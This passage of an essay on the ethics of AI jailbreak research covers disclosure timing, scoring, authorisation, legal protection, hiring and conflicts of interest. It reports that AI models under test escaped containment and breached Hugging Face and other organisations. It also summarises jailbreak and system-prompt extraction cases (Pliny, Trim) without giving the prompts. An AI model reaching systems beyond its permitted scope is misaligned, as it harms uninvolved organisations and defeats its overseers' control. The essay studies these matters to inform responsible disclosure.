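The scales differ a little on secrecy. The Forum gives a discovery score of zero to a jailbreak that takes a lot of money, special access or unusual infrastructure to find. Anthropic will also give a zero if a trusted reporter has kept the technique confidential. That is less reliable, since the reporter's silence doesn't stop somebody else from finding it. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving the full score to anything so easy to find that it might as well be public, but an assessor would have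 to guess how many other people could find it.

If a bounty programme pays by severity and grades a jailbreak after it becomes public, a researcher could increase her payment by leaking it. The programme should base payment on the severity at the time of the report and keep a separate, current rating for deciding how urgently to respond.

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 without considering whether they have been made public. The share of vendors affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, the number of subjects the technique works on for 30% and the quality of the answers for 30%. In the worked example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has average answer quality of 80% scores 6.95. For a transferable flaw,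 0DIN's score is more useful for judging how many developers need a warning, and the CJS scale is more useful for judging how urgently they need it.

### Publishing on day 0 or day 90

An example with invented numbers shows how much the date of publication can matter. Suppose a few criminals have found the jailbreak independently and together misuse it once a day. If the researcher publishes the full prompt, misuse rises to 20 times a day. If she publishes a general description, it rises to three times a day. A fix ends all misuse. She reports the flaw on day 0, and the table shows how many times people misuse it afterwards.

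| What she does | Developer fixes it on day 40 | Developer never fixes it (first 180 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the prompt on day 0 | 40 × 20 = 800 | 180 × 20 = 3,600 |
| Publishes the prompt on day 90 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 90 × 1 + 90 × 20 = 1,890 |
| Publishes a general description on day 90 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 90 × 1 + 90 × 3 = 360 |
| Publishes nothing | 40 × 1 = 40 | 180 × 1 = 180 |

If the developer fixes the flaw on day 40, waiting until day 90 to publish prevents 760 misuses. Publishing at once might make the developer work faster, but the fix would have to be ready within two days to keep misuse as low. Few developers could test a new filter properly in that time.

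Once she has checked that the fix works, she could publish before day 90, since waiting the extra 50 days would delay people who could learn from the finding. If the flaw also affects other developers' systems, she should time publication by the slowest developer's fix.

If the developer never fixes the flaw, the 90-day wait still prevents 1,710 misuses, but after day 90 the harm grows as fast as if she had published at the start. Silence allows the fewest misuses in that column. However, the table assumes that publication has no effect on the developer, which people who favour deadlines would reject. If publishing the prompt on day 90 did force a fix, the fix would have to come within four and a half days of publication to leave fewer misuses than silence over 180 days. Over two years, silence would allow 730 misuses, so the fix would have to come within 32 days. The argument that publication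 pressures developers into fixing flaws is therefore much stronger for a flaw that would otherwise stay open for years.

A general description has better odds in both cases. Over two years, it would be better than silence if the fix arrived within about 213 days, although it probably puts less pressure on the developer than a working prompt does.

These results depend heavily on how many criminals already have the jailbreak. If they were misusing it 15 times a day before she published, the first column would show 800 misuses for publishing on day 0 and 600 for day 90. Evidence of active misuse should therefore shorten an embargo, but it still isn't a reason to publish the prompt.

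Developers can fix a particular jailbreak method, but they may never fix the wider weakness behind it. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't excuse a developer for leaving a particular jailbreak open. But a researcher who promises to withhold everything until the model is safe would never be able to publish.

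### The dispute over open offensive tools

Security professionals have argued for decades about whether to publish their attack tools. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's work on simulating attackers, describes both sides in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. Openness helped defenders because one person would publish an attack, another would build a tool for it, and a third would work out how to detect it. Beginners also learned from this material.

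Criminals and spies have also used published attack tools. State-backed hackers began using Mimikatz, a free tool for stealing Windows passwords, almost as soon as it came out, and ransomware gangs have used tools made for authorised tests. Supporters of publication reply that capable attackers would have found the methods anyway and kept them secret. Fussell has generally thought that sharing among professionals does more good than harm, provided they consider who is listening.

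Fussell doubts that this balance will last, because developers train many models on internet text, including published research on attacks. Turning a description into a working attack used to take skill and many failed attempts, which gave defenders some time. A model can now do much of that work for a beginner. He expects the most advanced research to move into invitation-only groups, and he sees early signs of this in conference talks that leave out the full code.

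Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 gives him some support. The least-skilled users employed about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). The share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic compiled the figures from summaries of each account's activity, and they cover only people it caught and cases with enough detail to assess. They don't show whether the models learned these techniques from published offensive research or ordinary technical manuals, so they support his claim about beginners better than his claim about training data.

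Fussell's argument also applies differently to jailbreaks. Anyone who can copy a jailbreak prompt can use it without practice, so publishing one never gave defenders much time. The greater danger from training data may be that models learn to write new jailbreaks from detailed accounts of old ones. But developers can also use those accounts to train models to refuse. Neither effect would be a good reason to withhold a success rate or a broad description of the class of jailbreak.

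If researchers withhold everything, outsiders can't check a claimed jailbreak or test a new defence against it. Fussell accepts that private groups would make it harder for newcomers to enter the field, and that security vendors that rely on public research would have to pay for partnerships. IBM would probably cope better than most, because it sells expertise that would become scarcer. Joey Melo, who taught himself about AI, might have found it harder to start if research had been private.

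Software flaws and jailbreaks also differ in who can fix them. Anthropic argues that public disclosure of software flaws shows defenders what to fix and helps them more than it helps attackers. That argument works because thousands of organisations can each install a patch. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, only the developer can fix a jailbreak, and a private report gives the developer everything it needs. Publishing the jailbreak prompt helps defenders more when the model is open-weight, because any company that runs a copy may need to add its own filter.

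Some people who would use a published jailbreak prompt have very little expertise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. But they also think that indefinite NDAs leave people to choose between permanent silence and posting on X, and that many choose X. One commenter on OpenAI's biology bounty wrote that signing an NDA in this area "is a lot to ask". Letting researchers describe their work after a fixed period might therefore keep more prompts private than forbidding them to say anything.

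### Pliny's posts about Fable 5

A pseudonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator took the opposite approach with Fable 5. He publicly claimed that he had bypassed its safeguards on sensitive cyber and chemistry topics, and he posted what he said was its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic denied that the posts proved a real jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which relies on SecurityWeek's reporting. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the system prompt is genuine or complete.

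The public evidence doesn't show who was right. Both sides had something to gain, since Pliny's reputation depends on breaking new models and Anthropic had just released this one. The posts gave attackers some hints, yet the public still couldn't tell whether the safeguards had failed. An independent tester with the full prompts could have checked whether the answers went beyond textbook material. If they didn't, the cyber part would count as informational on the CJS scale, regardless of how many people had seen it.

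Publishing a system prompt is less obviously harmful. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and says that getting Claude to reveal one isn't a cybersecurity risk. Mascellino reports that researchers at the security company Cato Networks disagree, arguing that knowing the exact wording lets an attacker work around each instruction instead of guessing. Both could be right if the wording saves an attacker time but the most important protections are in separate filters.

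### Trim's move from tutorial to product

The Cato researchers were studying Trim, the seller of the attack tool built on jailbroken Claude models. Trim first appeared on a Russian-language forum on 31 March 2026 with a tutorial on six ways to get round the safeguards of Claude Opus. Another user confirmed in a detailed reply that they worked. On 21 June, Trim returned with a product that scanned websites for weaknesses and offered free access to the first 50 testers. Trim claimed to have paid $4 for grey-market access to Claude.

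The move took 82 days, which is less than a standard 90-day embargo. If a researcher had published the same material on the day she reported the flaws, somebody could have built a product from it before the developer's deadline. But Trim wrote the tutorial himself, so he had a head start on anyone who only read it. Mascellino gives no sales figures, and much of what Cato knows about the tool comes from Trim's own advertising.

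Trim also said that one of the tool's prompts came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Fable 5 had been out for only 12 days when he advertised the tool. Pliny had posted a supposed copy of the prompt, but Mascellino doesn't say where Trim got his copy, so it would be unfair to blame Pliny for the product. A researcher who posts this kind of material often can't find out who used it.

### What the invented researcher could publish

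On 2 February, the researcher could safely say that she had found a jailbreak affecting several developers' models. She could also say when she reported it, what broad type of harm it allowed, roughly how often it worked, how many developers replied and how many say they have fixed it. She should leave out the prompts, the harmful answers and any detail of the class that would help somebody rebuild the method.

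The hardest choice is whether to name the developers. Customers would like to know which models are still vulnerable, and a developer that ignored her for 90 days deserves some bad publicity, but naming it would also tell attackers which models to target. She could name the developers that have confirmed a fix, if they agree, and give only the number of those that haven't. If there are only a few large developers, readers may be able to identify the unnamed ones by elimination, so she should check for this before she publishes. By then she will also be working for one of their competitors, so a coordinator could name them more credibly.

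## Permission to keep attacking systems as a defender

By the time the researcher publishes her general description in February, she will have spent 11 weeks attacking models for her new employer. Somebody has to decide whether each test may go ahead, and somebody has to decide whether she is suitable to run it. Arguments about hackers in defensive jobs often confuse these two decisions. A tester needs permission for every test even if her record is spotless, and getting it doesn't show that she is honest.

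### What a written authorisation has to state

The codes of conduct require authorisation but mostly let the people involved decide what it contains. In practice, authorisation is a document in which the owner of a system allows named people to attack that system. The document should cover at least six points. The examples below are for an invented first assignment, a test of a new version of her employer's chatbot.

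| Point | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The internal test copy of the chatbot, and no customer's copy | The test spreads to a service people are using |
| Owner | The developer, with written consent from the company that hosts the test copy | The permission comes from someone who had no right to give it |
| Methods | Conversation and automated prompts; no deceiving staff, no attacks on the login system | The owner takes the test for a real attack |
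| Dates | 23 November to 4 December 2026 | Someone relies on an old permission months later |
| Data | Invented customer records only; transcripts stay on company servers for 60 days | Real people's data ends up in a tester's files |
| Stop conditions | Stop and phone a named manager if the model reaches an outside system or reveals real personal data | The tester carries on to see how far it goes |

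Stop conditions need particular care with jailbreaks, which have no natural end. A tester who gets one forbidden answer may be tempted to ask for a worse one, so the document should also define how much proof is enough. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Anthropic's policy for people who test its computer systems allows only what is "minimally required" to show that a flaw exists, which is a good rule for employees too.

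The owner can be hard to identify. A chatbot may run on rented servers, use another company's search tool and appear inside hundreds of customers' products. The developer can permit attacks on its own model, but not on the search tool or a customer's website. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, raised a similar problem with US copyright officials, which is that a developer may invite researchers to test its model when the companies that run their own copies haven't agreed to any testing.

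For the same reason, her manager can't authorise an attack on anyone else's system. He can order the attack, and his signature may later show that it was his idea, but only the system's owner can consent to it. If the owner is a former client or a rival, the request also raises questions of loyalty.

### Testing without an invitation

A lot of jailbreaking happens without any such document. Independent researchers open ordinary accounts and attack the safeguards, although the terms they accepted forbid it. The new employee would be in the same position if she tried to jailbreak another company's chatbot at the weekend. In the US, researchers have looked to prosecutors, copyright officials and the companies for protection, with mixed results.

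In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough on its own for a charge. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner isn't acting in good faith, even if he calls it research. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before they charge anyone under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go against the specialists' advice.

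This protects researchers from the worst outcome, but a company can still sue them under the same Act because the policy has no effect on civil liability, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department could withdraw it.

The policy is also limited to security flaws. A chatbot that treats some customers worse because of their race has a serious fault, but it probably isn't a security flaw. A jailbreak that extracts weapons instructions is easier to call a security flaw, though a prosecutor might disagree. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI but still didn't have it in January 2026.

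### The failed request for a copyright exemption

Copyright law also worried researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, but the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. Ordinary security research already has an exemption, and Copyright Office records show that nobody opposed renewing it in 2024. In the same round, researchers asked for a new exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including bias and harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported them. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

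Her reasons, which appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were more favourable to researchers than the result. She found that section 1201 wasn't what stood in their way. They had complained about three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A banned researcher might open a new account or borrow a colleague's. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that logging in with valid credentials isn't circumvention, even without authorisation. Breaking into the login system would be different.
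- **Rate limits**, which restrict how many requests a user can send. Researchers mostly deal with these by waiting longer between requests, which is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
- **Safeguards.** The model processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt, so on the evidence she had, the prompt didn't seem to bypass or disable a lock. She thought this might be true even of the strings of seemingly random text that Zou and colleagues used in 2023.

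A researcher who writes jailbreak prompts can therefore be fairly confident that she isn't violating section 1201. But a court could disagree, and Perlmutter added that she wasn't condoning violations of a platform's terms. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, an official at the Copyright Office, also said the decision was not a judgement on the research itself. Perlmutter suggested that lawmakers or another agency might be better placed to address the issue, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

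She did identify the companies' control of their own platforms as a barrier. A company can close a researcher's account without going to court, and the researcher may have no way to appeal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that the threat of a ban discourages people from showing that a system is unsafe. It noted that much of the existing research came from laboratories directly connected to the companies they assessed, while thousands of less well-connected researchers might not take the risk.

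A ban could also disrupt coordinated disclosure. The researcher in the invented timetable plans to ask each developer for a progress report on 4 January. She may also want to retest the jailbreak, but she can't if the developer has closed her account because of the prompts in her original report.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

HackerOne (2026) tried to fill part of this gap in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The company also grants researchers limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports them if somebody else brings a claim over authorised research.

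HackerOne doesn't want companies to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established good practice. A company also can't later withdraw safe harbour protection from research that qualified. This matters to a researcher because a company may be less willing to protect her once it has read her report. But adopting the safe harbour doesn't change which systems a programme covers, so she still has to check the scope.

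| | Criminal charges | Lawsuit by the company | Account ban | Claims by third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy (2022) | Federal prosecutors shouldn't charge good-faith security research | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible |
| Copyright decision (2024) | No exemption, though jailbreak prompts probably don't break section 1201 | Still possible, for instance for breach of contract | Still possible | Still possible |
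| HackerOne's safe harbour (2026) | Can't bind prosecutors, but shows that the owner gave permission | The company promises not to sue | Limited exemptions from the terms of service | The company promises support, but the claim can go ahead |

HackerOne's promise applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a prompt makes a chatbot send messages through another company's email service, that company hasn't promised anything. Support from the adopter might mean paying for a lawyer or just writing a letter, so a researcher should ask which before she starts. She should also ask whether the exemptions from the terms of service protect her account, because a promise not to sue is of limited use if she loses the account halfway through the work.

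The safe harbour also applies only to companies that choose to adopt it. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted these terms. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects outside red teamers through an application process and decides what they work on.

A researcher who can't get permission can test open-weight models on her own computer, where nobody can ban her. Klyman, Longpre and their co-authors noticed that independent work clustered on Meta's open models for this reason. Testing open models is sensible for a small project, but it tells her less about the safeguards on the systems most people use.

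Klyman and colleagues also claimed, too strongly, that safety testing adds no safety risks because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. They were right that hiding flaws is a poor defence, but testing can leave dangerous transcripts behind, and by 2026 it could also harm organisations uninvolved in the test.

### When a test reaches someone else's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could turn vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI had intended to keep the models off the internet. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* calls the incident a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity.

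Hugging Face had not agreed to any test. OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own test environment, but that permission did not cover anything outside it, whatever the models did next. A model can't hold a permission or compensate anyone, so the organisation that ran the test remains responsible.

Hugging Face at first had to deal with the attack without help from OpenAI, the company best placed to explain it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't establish until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August technical report. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three real organisations during security evaluations, some of which dated back to April.

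Whoever has a duty to contain a test therefore also has a duty to notice when containment fails. Somebody should watch the test and have the power to end it without asking a manager. Before it starts, the team should know whom to call at the companies whose systems the model might plausibly reach. These precautions make testing slower and more expensive, which a developer in a hurry to release a model may resent, but skipping them shifts the burden to people who gain nothing from the test.

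If a model does get out of the test environment, the tester should stop it, preserve the logs and tell the affected organisation the same day, even if she isn't yet certain what happened. "Our test may have entered your network at these times" is enough for the organisation to start protecting itself. The organisation will then need to know which systems the model reached, what data it copied and whether anything is still running. The tester shouldn't enter the network to find out, because she has no right to be there. The affected organisation should decide whether she returns or deletes any copied data, and the developer should pay for the clean-up.

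The public needs to know who was affected and who was responsible, but it doesn't need enough detail to repeat the escape. The affected organisation is entitled to much more detail and should see any public account before publication.

An employee who discovers that her test has gone wrong may fear losing her job, particularly if she is new. Her employer can help by having someone senior approve each test and by treating a prompt report as good conduct. It would be unfair to blame a junior tester for a containment system that her employer designed and approved.

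### Three kinds of history

Even with careful rules for each test, an employer must still decide whom to hire. Some applicants have attacked systems only with permission, others probed systems without permission but did no apparent harm, and a few committed crimes.

People who have always worked with permission are the easiest to hire, because they are used to written limits and former clients can describe how they behaved. But they tend to have had the contacts or qualifications needed to get authorised work. An employer that hires only them will miss some talented people and may trust a clean record too much.

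Unauthorised but harmless probing is common among people who teach themselves. The case for hiring them is that developers often gave outsiders no lawful way to learn on real systems, and some of these people reported what they found. But the person who calls the probing harmless is usually the one who did it, and she may not know what a test disrupted. She has also shown that she will break a rule she thinks is silly.

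How much past attacks should count against someone usually depends on the details. The Justice Department distinguishes someone who merely breaks a website's terms from someone who knowingly opens other users' emails, and an employer could sensibly do the same. Jailbreaking a chatbot from your own account and reporting the result shouldn't count heavily against anyone, but reading strangers' conversations to see whether it is possible should, even if the person never used what she read.

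A criminal past is the hardest to assess. A former criminal may know more about how criminals work than anyone could learn from a textbook, and he has one less reason to stay honest if he can't get honest work. But his victims may reasonably object to his crime counting as a qualification, and a defensive job could give him much better access than he had before. Employers may also fear that customers will leave when they find out.

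### Marcus Hutchins

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for stopping WannaCry, a malicious program that was spreading rapidly around the world and locking people's files. He registered a web address he found in its code, which turned out to work as an off switch. That August, the FBI arrested him on suspicion of writing Kronos, a program for stealing online banking details, and a related tool.

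Many security professionals defended Hutchins and thought the case looked weak. A month later, KrebsOnSecurity published research suggesting that he had a fairly long history of making and selling malware under dozens of aliases (KrebsOnSecurity, 2019). Hutchins pleaded guilty in April 2019. He faced up to ten years in prison, but in July Judge J.P. Stadtmueller sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release. According to Courthouse News, the judge considered stopping WannaCry far more consequential than the malware, and waived the fines because Hutchins couldn't pay them. Moreno (2019), in *No prison for British cyber expert in malware case*, quotes the judge as saying that Hutchins had "turned the corner" and notes that he had accepted responsibility.

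MIT Technology Review's *A light sentence for a famous hacker* claimed that Hutchins's sentence had made the world safer. The claim is understandable, because he had moved into defensive work before his arrest, and a long prison term would have taken him away from it and might have discouraged others from changing sides. But a judge's decision about how much to punish someone for the past doesn't settle what an employer should let him access. An employer might agree with the whole judgment and still not give him access to bank customers' data in his first week.

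Very few applicants have stopped a global attack, as Marcus Hutchins did with WannaCry, so an employer can't hold everyone else to that standard. And the people who lost money to banking malware weren't necessarily the people he protected from WannaCry. Marcy Wheeler, an independent journalist who covered the sentencing, noted that prosecutors hadn't convincingly tied specific losses to the malware, and thought they should never have brought the case.

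### The incident responders who joined BlackCat

The opposite case involved three Americans whose job was to help victims of cyberattacks. Ryan Goldberg supervised incident response at the security firm Sygnia. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs for clients of DigitalMint. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

In 2023 the three men themselves attacked companies, using ransomware from a gang known as ALPHV or BlackCat. They agreed to give the gang 20% of any ransom, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. One victim, a medical device company in Florida, paid about $1.2 million. They also attacked a doctor's office, and patient data leaked.

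Martino also betrayed his own clients by selling their negotiating positions to the gang, which let it demand as much as each client could pay, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. CyberScoop reports that he also gave the gang the clients' insurance limits and that five companies lost a combined $75.3 million. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison, and in July 2026 a court sentenced Martino to 70 months.

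Information Age's *Cybersecurity professionals jailed for ransom attacks* notes that prosecutors didn't accuse DigitalMint or Sygnia of taking part. Goldberg and Martin had both served in the US military, and on paper they must have looked like safer choices than Hutchins. A partner's letter to the court described Martin's guilt and remorse. His remorse may be sincere, but remorse after an arrest does little to help an employer prevent the crime.

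The BlackCat case is more useful as evidence about access than about the honesty of incident responders. Three criminals don't show that a large profession is especially dishonest, just as Hutchins doesn't show that malware authors usually reform. Martino knew what his clients would pay and could talk privately to the people demanding the money. The fraud would have been much harder if a second negotiator had handled the insurance details, or if Martino couldn't have contacted the gang without a colleague seeing it, whereas a criminal record check wouldn't have had the same effect.

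### Criteria based on conduct

Employers would do better to consider candour, repair, time elapsed, supervision and limited access than to judge applicants by whichever of these stories they find more vivid.

Candour means the applicant gives an accurate account of what she did, including the parts the employer would be unlikely to discover. The employer should compare her account with court records and with what former clients are free to say. An applicant who may still face charges should talk to a lawyer first, and an employer shouldn't treat that as dishonesty. Hutchins waited 20 months after his arrest to plead guilty, and an employer shouldn't hold that against him, since a defendant is entitled to contest the case.

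Repair means what she did for the people she harmed or exposed, such as reporting the flaw, returning the data, repaying money or helping investigators. Good work for other people deserves some credit, but less. Hutchins did a great deal of that work, through his blog and by helping to stop WannaCry, but there is little public record of him repairing the harm to Kronos's victims.

Time since the offence matters most if the applicant had chances to offend again and didn't take them. Two years of honest work with access to sensitive systems is better evidence of reform than five years away from computers. No fixed period suits every offence, but an employer should worry more about a recent betrayal of a client than about malware someone wrote long ago.

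The employer is responsible for supervising recruits and limiting their access, and it should do both for everyone it hires. The BlackCat defendants had no known offences to disclose in 2022, so only these controls could have stopped them. Someone convicted of selling malware six years ago might begin by testing copies of a model that contain only invented data, while a colleague reviews the logs. If a year passes without problems, the employer could add access to unfixed flaws, one project at a time. A recruit with a clean record should start under the same limits but might have them lifted sooner.

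This approach has drawbacks. Small firms may not have a second person to review work, and close supervision can drive away experienced people who don't need it. An employer that can't supervise a recruit with a serious conviction should probably not put him in a sensitive job. But it should see that as a limit on what it can safely offer. Another firm could reasonably hire him.

### Vetted access to AI models

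AI developers face a similar decision with their customers. A defender checking whether a flaw is exploitable may ask a model for the same thing a criminal would, so a filter that checks only the wording will either allow both requests or block both. Vetting customers before granting them access lets developers also consider who is asking.

OpenAI started one such scheme in February, and its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the scheme as a way to speed up defence while keeping basic safeguards for everybody. In April it expanded from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, 2026). The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's model with fewer restrictions on security work. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for a whole team,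 and people who want more access must provide further proof that they are defenders (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the general principle that access should increase with trust and safeguards.

This is better than refusing everyone because defenders can use capable models sooner, and a developer that knows who its users are can investigate misuse and withdraw one person's access instead of restricting them all.

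Many security researchers still feel shut out. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes vetting schemes and filters that hinder legitimate defenders as well as people who research attacks. Some of their anger is directed at the government. After the US restricted Fable 5 in June, dozens of security leaders warned that the decision could weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, told Axios that officials had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

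The complaint about independents is partly right. OpenAI's scheme accepts individuals, but proving that you are a defender is surely easier with a job title and a company email address. Someone who came to jailbreaking from psychology may have neither, and a researcher who works under a pseudonym would have to reveal their identity to OpenAI. If the independents who fail the checks are also the people most likely to find unusual flaws, the developer suffers too, by missing some of those flaws.

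Identity checks can also let in people who will misuse the access. In 2023, Goldberg, Martin and Martino could all have given their real names and shown that they worked in incident response, so vetting would probably have let them in. A developer therefore needs to monitor how people use the access and set clear rules about who reads the logs, since defenders' prompts may contain their clients' secrets. It should also publish its criteria, let rejected applicants appeal, and accept references from universities or open-source maintainers in place of an employer's.

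Vetted access doesn't authorise anyone to attack a particular system. A researcher whom OpenAI has approved for its most permissive model still needs a website owner's consent before she uses the model on the site. If she got her access through an employer's team, it should end the day she leaves.

### What employers owe red teamers

A red teamer may spend her working day asking for instructions for violence, abuse or fraud, and reading the answers to see whether they would work. Sinha and colleagues' comparison with content moderation is plausible, because both jobs involve repeated exposure to disturbing material. Red teaming could be worse in that a red teamer often has to think up the request herself, rather than review what other people wrote, and argue for it over a long conversation, sometimes in the voice of someone she would find repulsive. It may also be easier, because much of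 what she reads is invented and she can choose when to stop. There is little direct evidence on how many red teamers suffer lasting harm or which kinds of test are worst, so an employer shouldn't assume that its staff are fine because nobody has complained.

Some precautions are easy enough that employers needn't wait for better evidence. People should know what subjects an assignment involves before they accept it, and be free to refuse some of them without damaging their careers. A parent of young children, for example, may be happy to test for cyberattacks but unable to face child abuse scenarios. Managers can rotate people between subjects, automate the most repetitive tests, and blur images by default. They can also stop a test once the team has enough proof, which limits the dangerous material the company has to store.

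Counselling is useful only if people can speak freely. A strict NDA might make a tester afraid to tell a therapist what she has been reading, so the contract should explicitly allow her to. She doesn't need to repeat a prompt or name a client to explain why she isn't sleeping. The employer shouldn't learn what she said, and her manager shouldn't consider her request for help when deciding how much access to give her.

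Freelance testers are the easiest to overlook when a company arranges support. Some members of OpenAI's red-teaming network work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. A tester who works for several laboratories may see far more disturbing material overall than any one laboratory realises. A company that pays for a few hours of this work should also pay for some support and keep it available for a while after the contract ends.

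## Conflicts of interest and loyalty in the defensive job

A red teamer can have written permission for every test and still have a reason to prefer one result. She may own shares in the company she is testing, or have built the filter she is supposed to break. She then has a conflict of interest, meaning a duty to judge something fairly and a separate interest that could sway her. Having one isn't misconduct, and in a field this small most experienced people have several. But the people who rely on her work need to know about her conflicts, and need a way to check the work that doesn't depend on her honesty.

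### Selling protection against attacks one helped to make known

Someone who publishes an attack and then sells a defence against it profits from the alarm, so she has a reason to exaggerate the danger. She also has a reason to keep new attacks to herself, because nobody pays for protection against an attack that every developer has already fixed.

Gray Swan's customers include AI companies whose safeguards its founders had bypassed. In 2023, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson's research showed that adding random-looking strings to prompts could get past the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a regional edition's version of a Forbes article, reports that this gave them the idea for the company and that developers have since fixed the flaw. OpenAI became the first customer less than a month after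 the launch, followed by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. AI laboratories now provide most of Gray Swan's revenue, and investors recently valued the company at $200 million.

Gray Swan runs Arena, a platform where people attack AI models for prizes. Link (2026) explains in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that these attacks are used to train Shade, which attacks customers' systems automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while a system is running. Arena is usually said to have about 15,000 testers, but Kahn (2026) notes in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that this figure comes from its Discord chat server. Fredrikson said in Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* that not all of them enter every contest. Gray Swan now claims more than 23,000 testers on its website, but it is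 hard to know how many people regularly attack models on Arena.

The website also advertises that most of the attacks Gray Swan uses are still unpublished. Customers have good reason to want that, since criminals may find the same attacks next year. But it means the company earns money from knowing things that others don't. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, written by one of its investors, states that Gray Swan's product and its work for laboratories "are the same work". If a contestant finds a transferable flaw in a sponsor's model, the sponsor learns about it because it paid for the contest, while a developer that sponsors nothing might learn about it much later. Gray Swan may well warn such developers, but it doesn't seem to have published a rule requiring it to.

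Kolter's role at OpenAI creates a further conflict. He joined its board in 2024 and chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. Fortune (2024) reported that he took over as chair when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee, apparently because of concerns about conflicts of interest. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and may observe the for-profit board's meetings, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter therefore helps decide whether OpenAI's models are safe enough to release, while Gray Swan, which he co-founded, sells safety tests to OpenAI. Gray Swan also tests Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's models before their release, which gives it confidential knowledge of OpenAI's competitors. Both companies know about Kolter's role at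 OpenAI and still hire Gray Swan.

All of this is public. When Kolter joined the board, OpenAI described him as Gray Swan's chief technical advisor, which understates his stake as a co-founder. A conference biography, Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, lists both positions, and Madrona mentions the board seat in its case for investing. But there doesn't seem to be a public statement of when he recuses himself from a decision. OpenAI may have a strict private rule about Gray Swan's contracts and test results, but outsiders can't tell whether he follows it.

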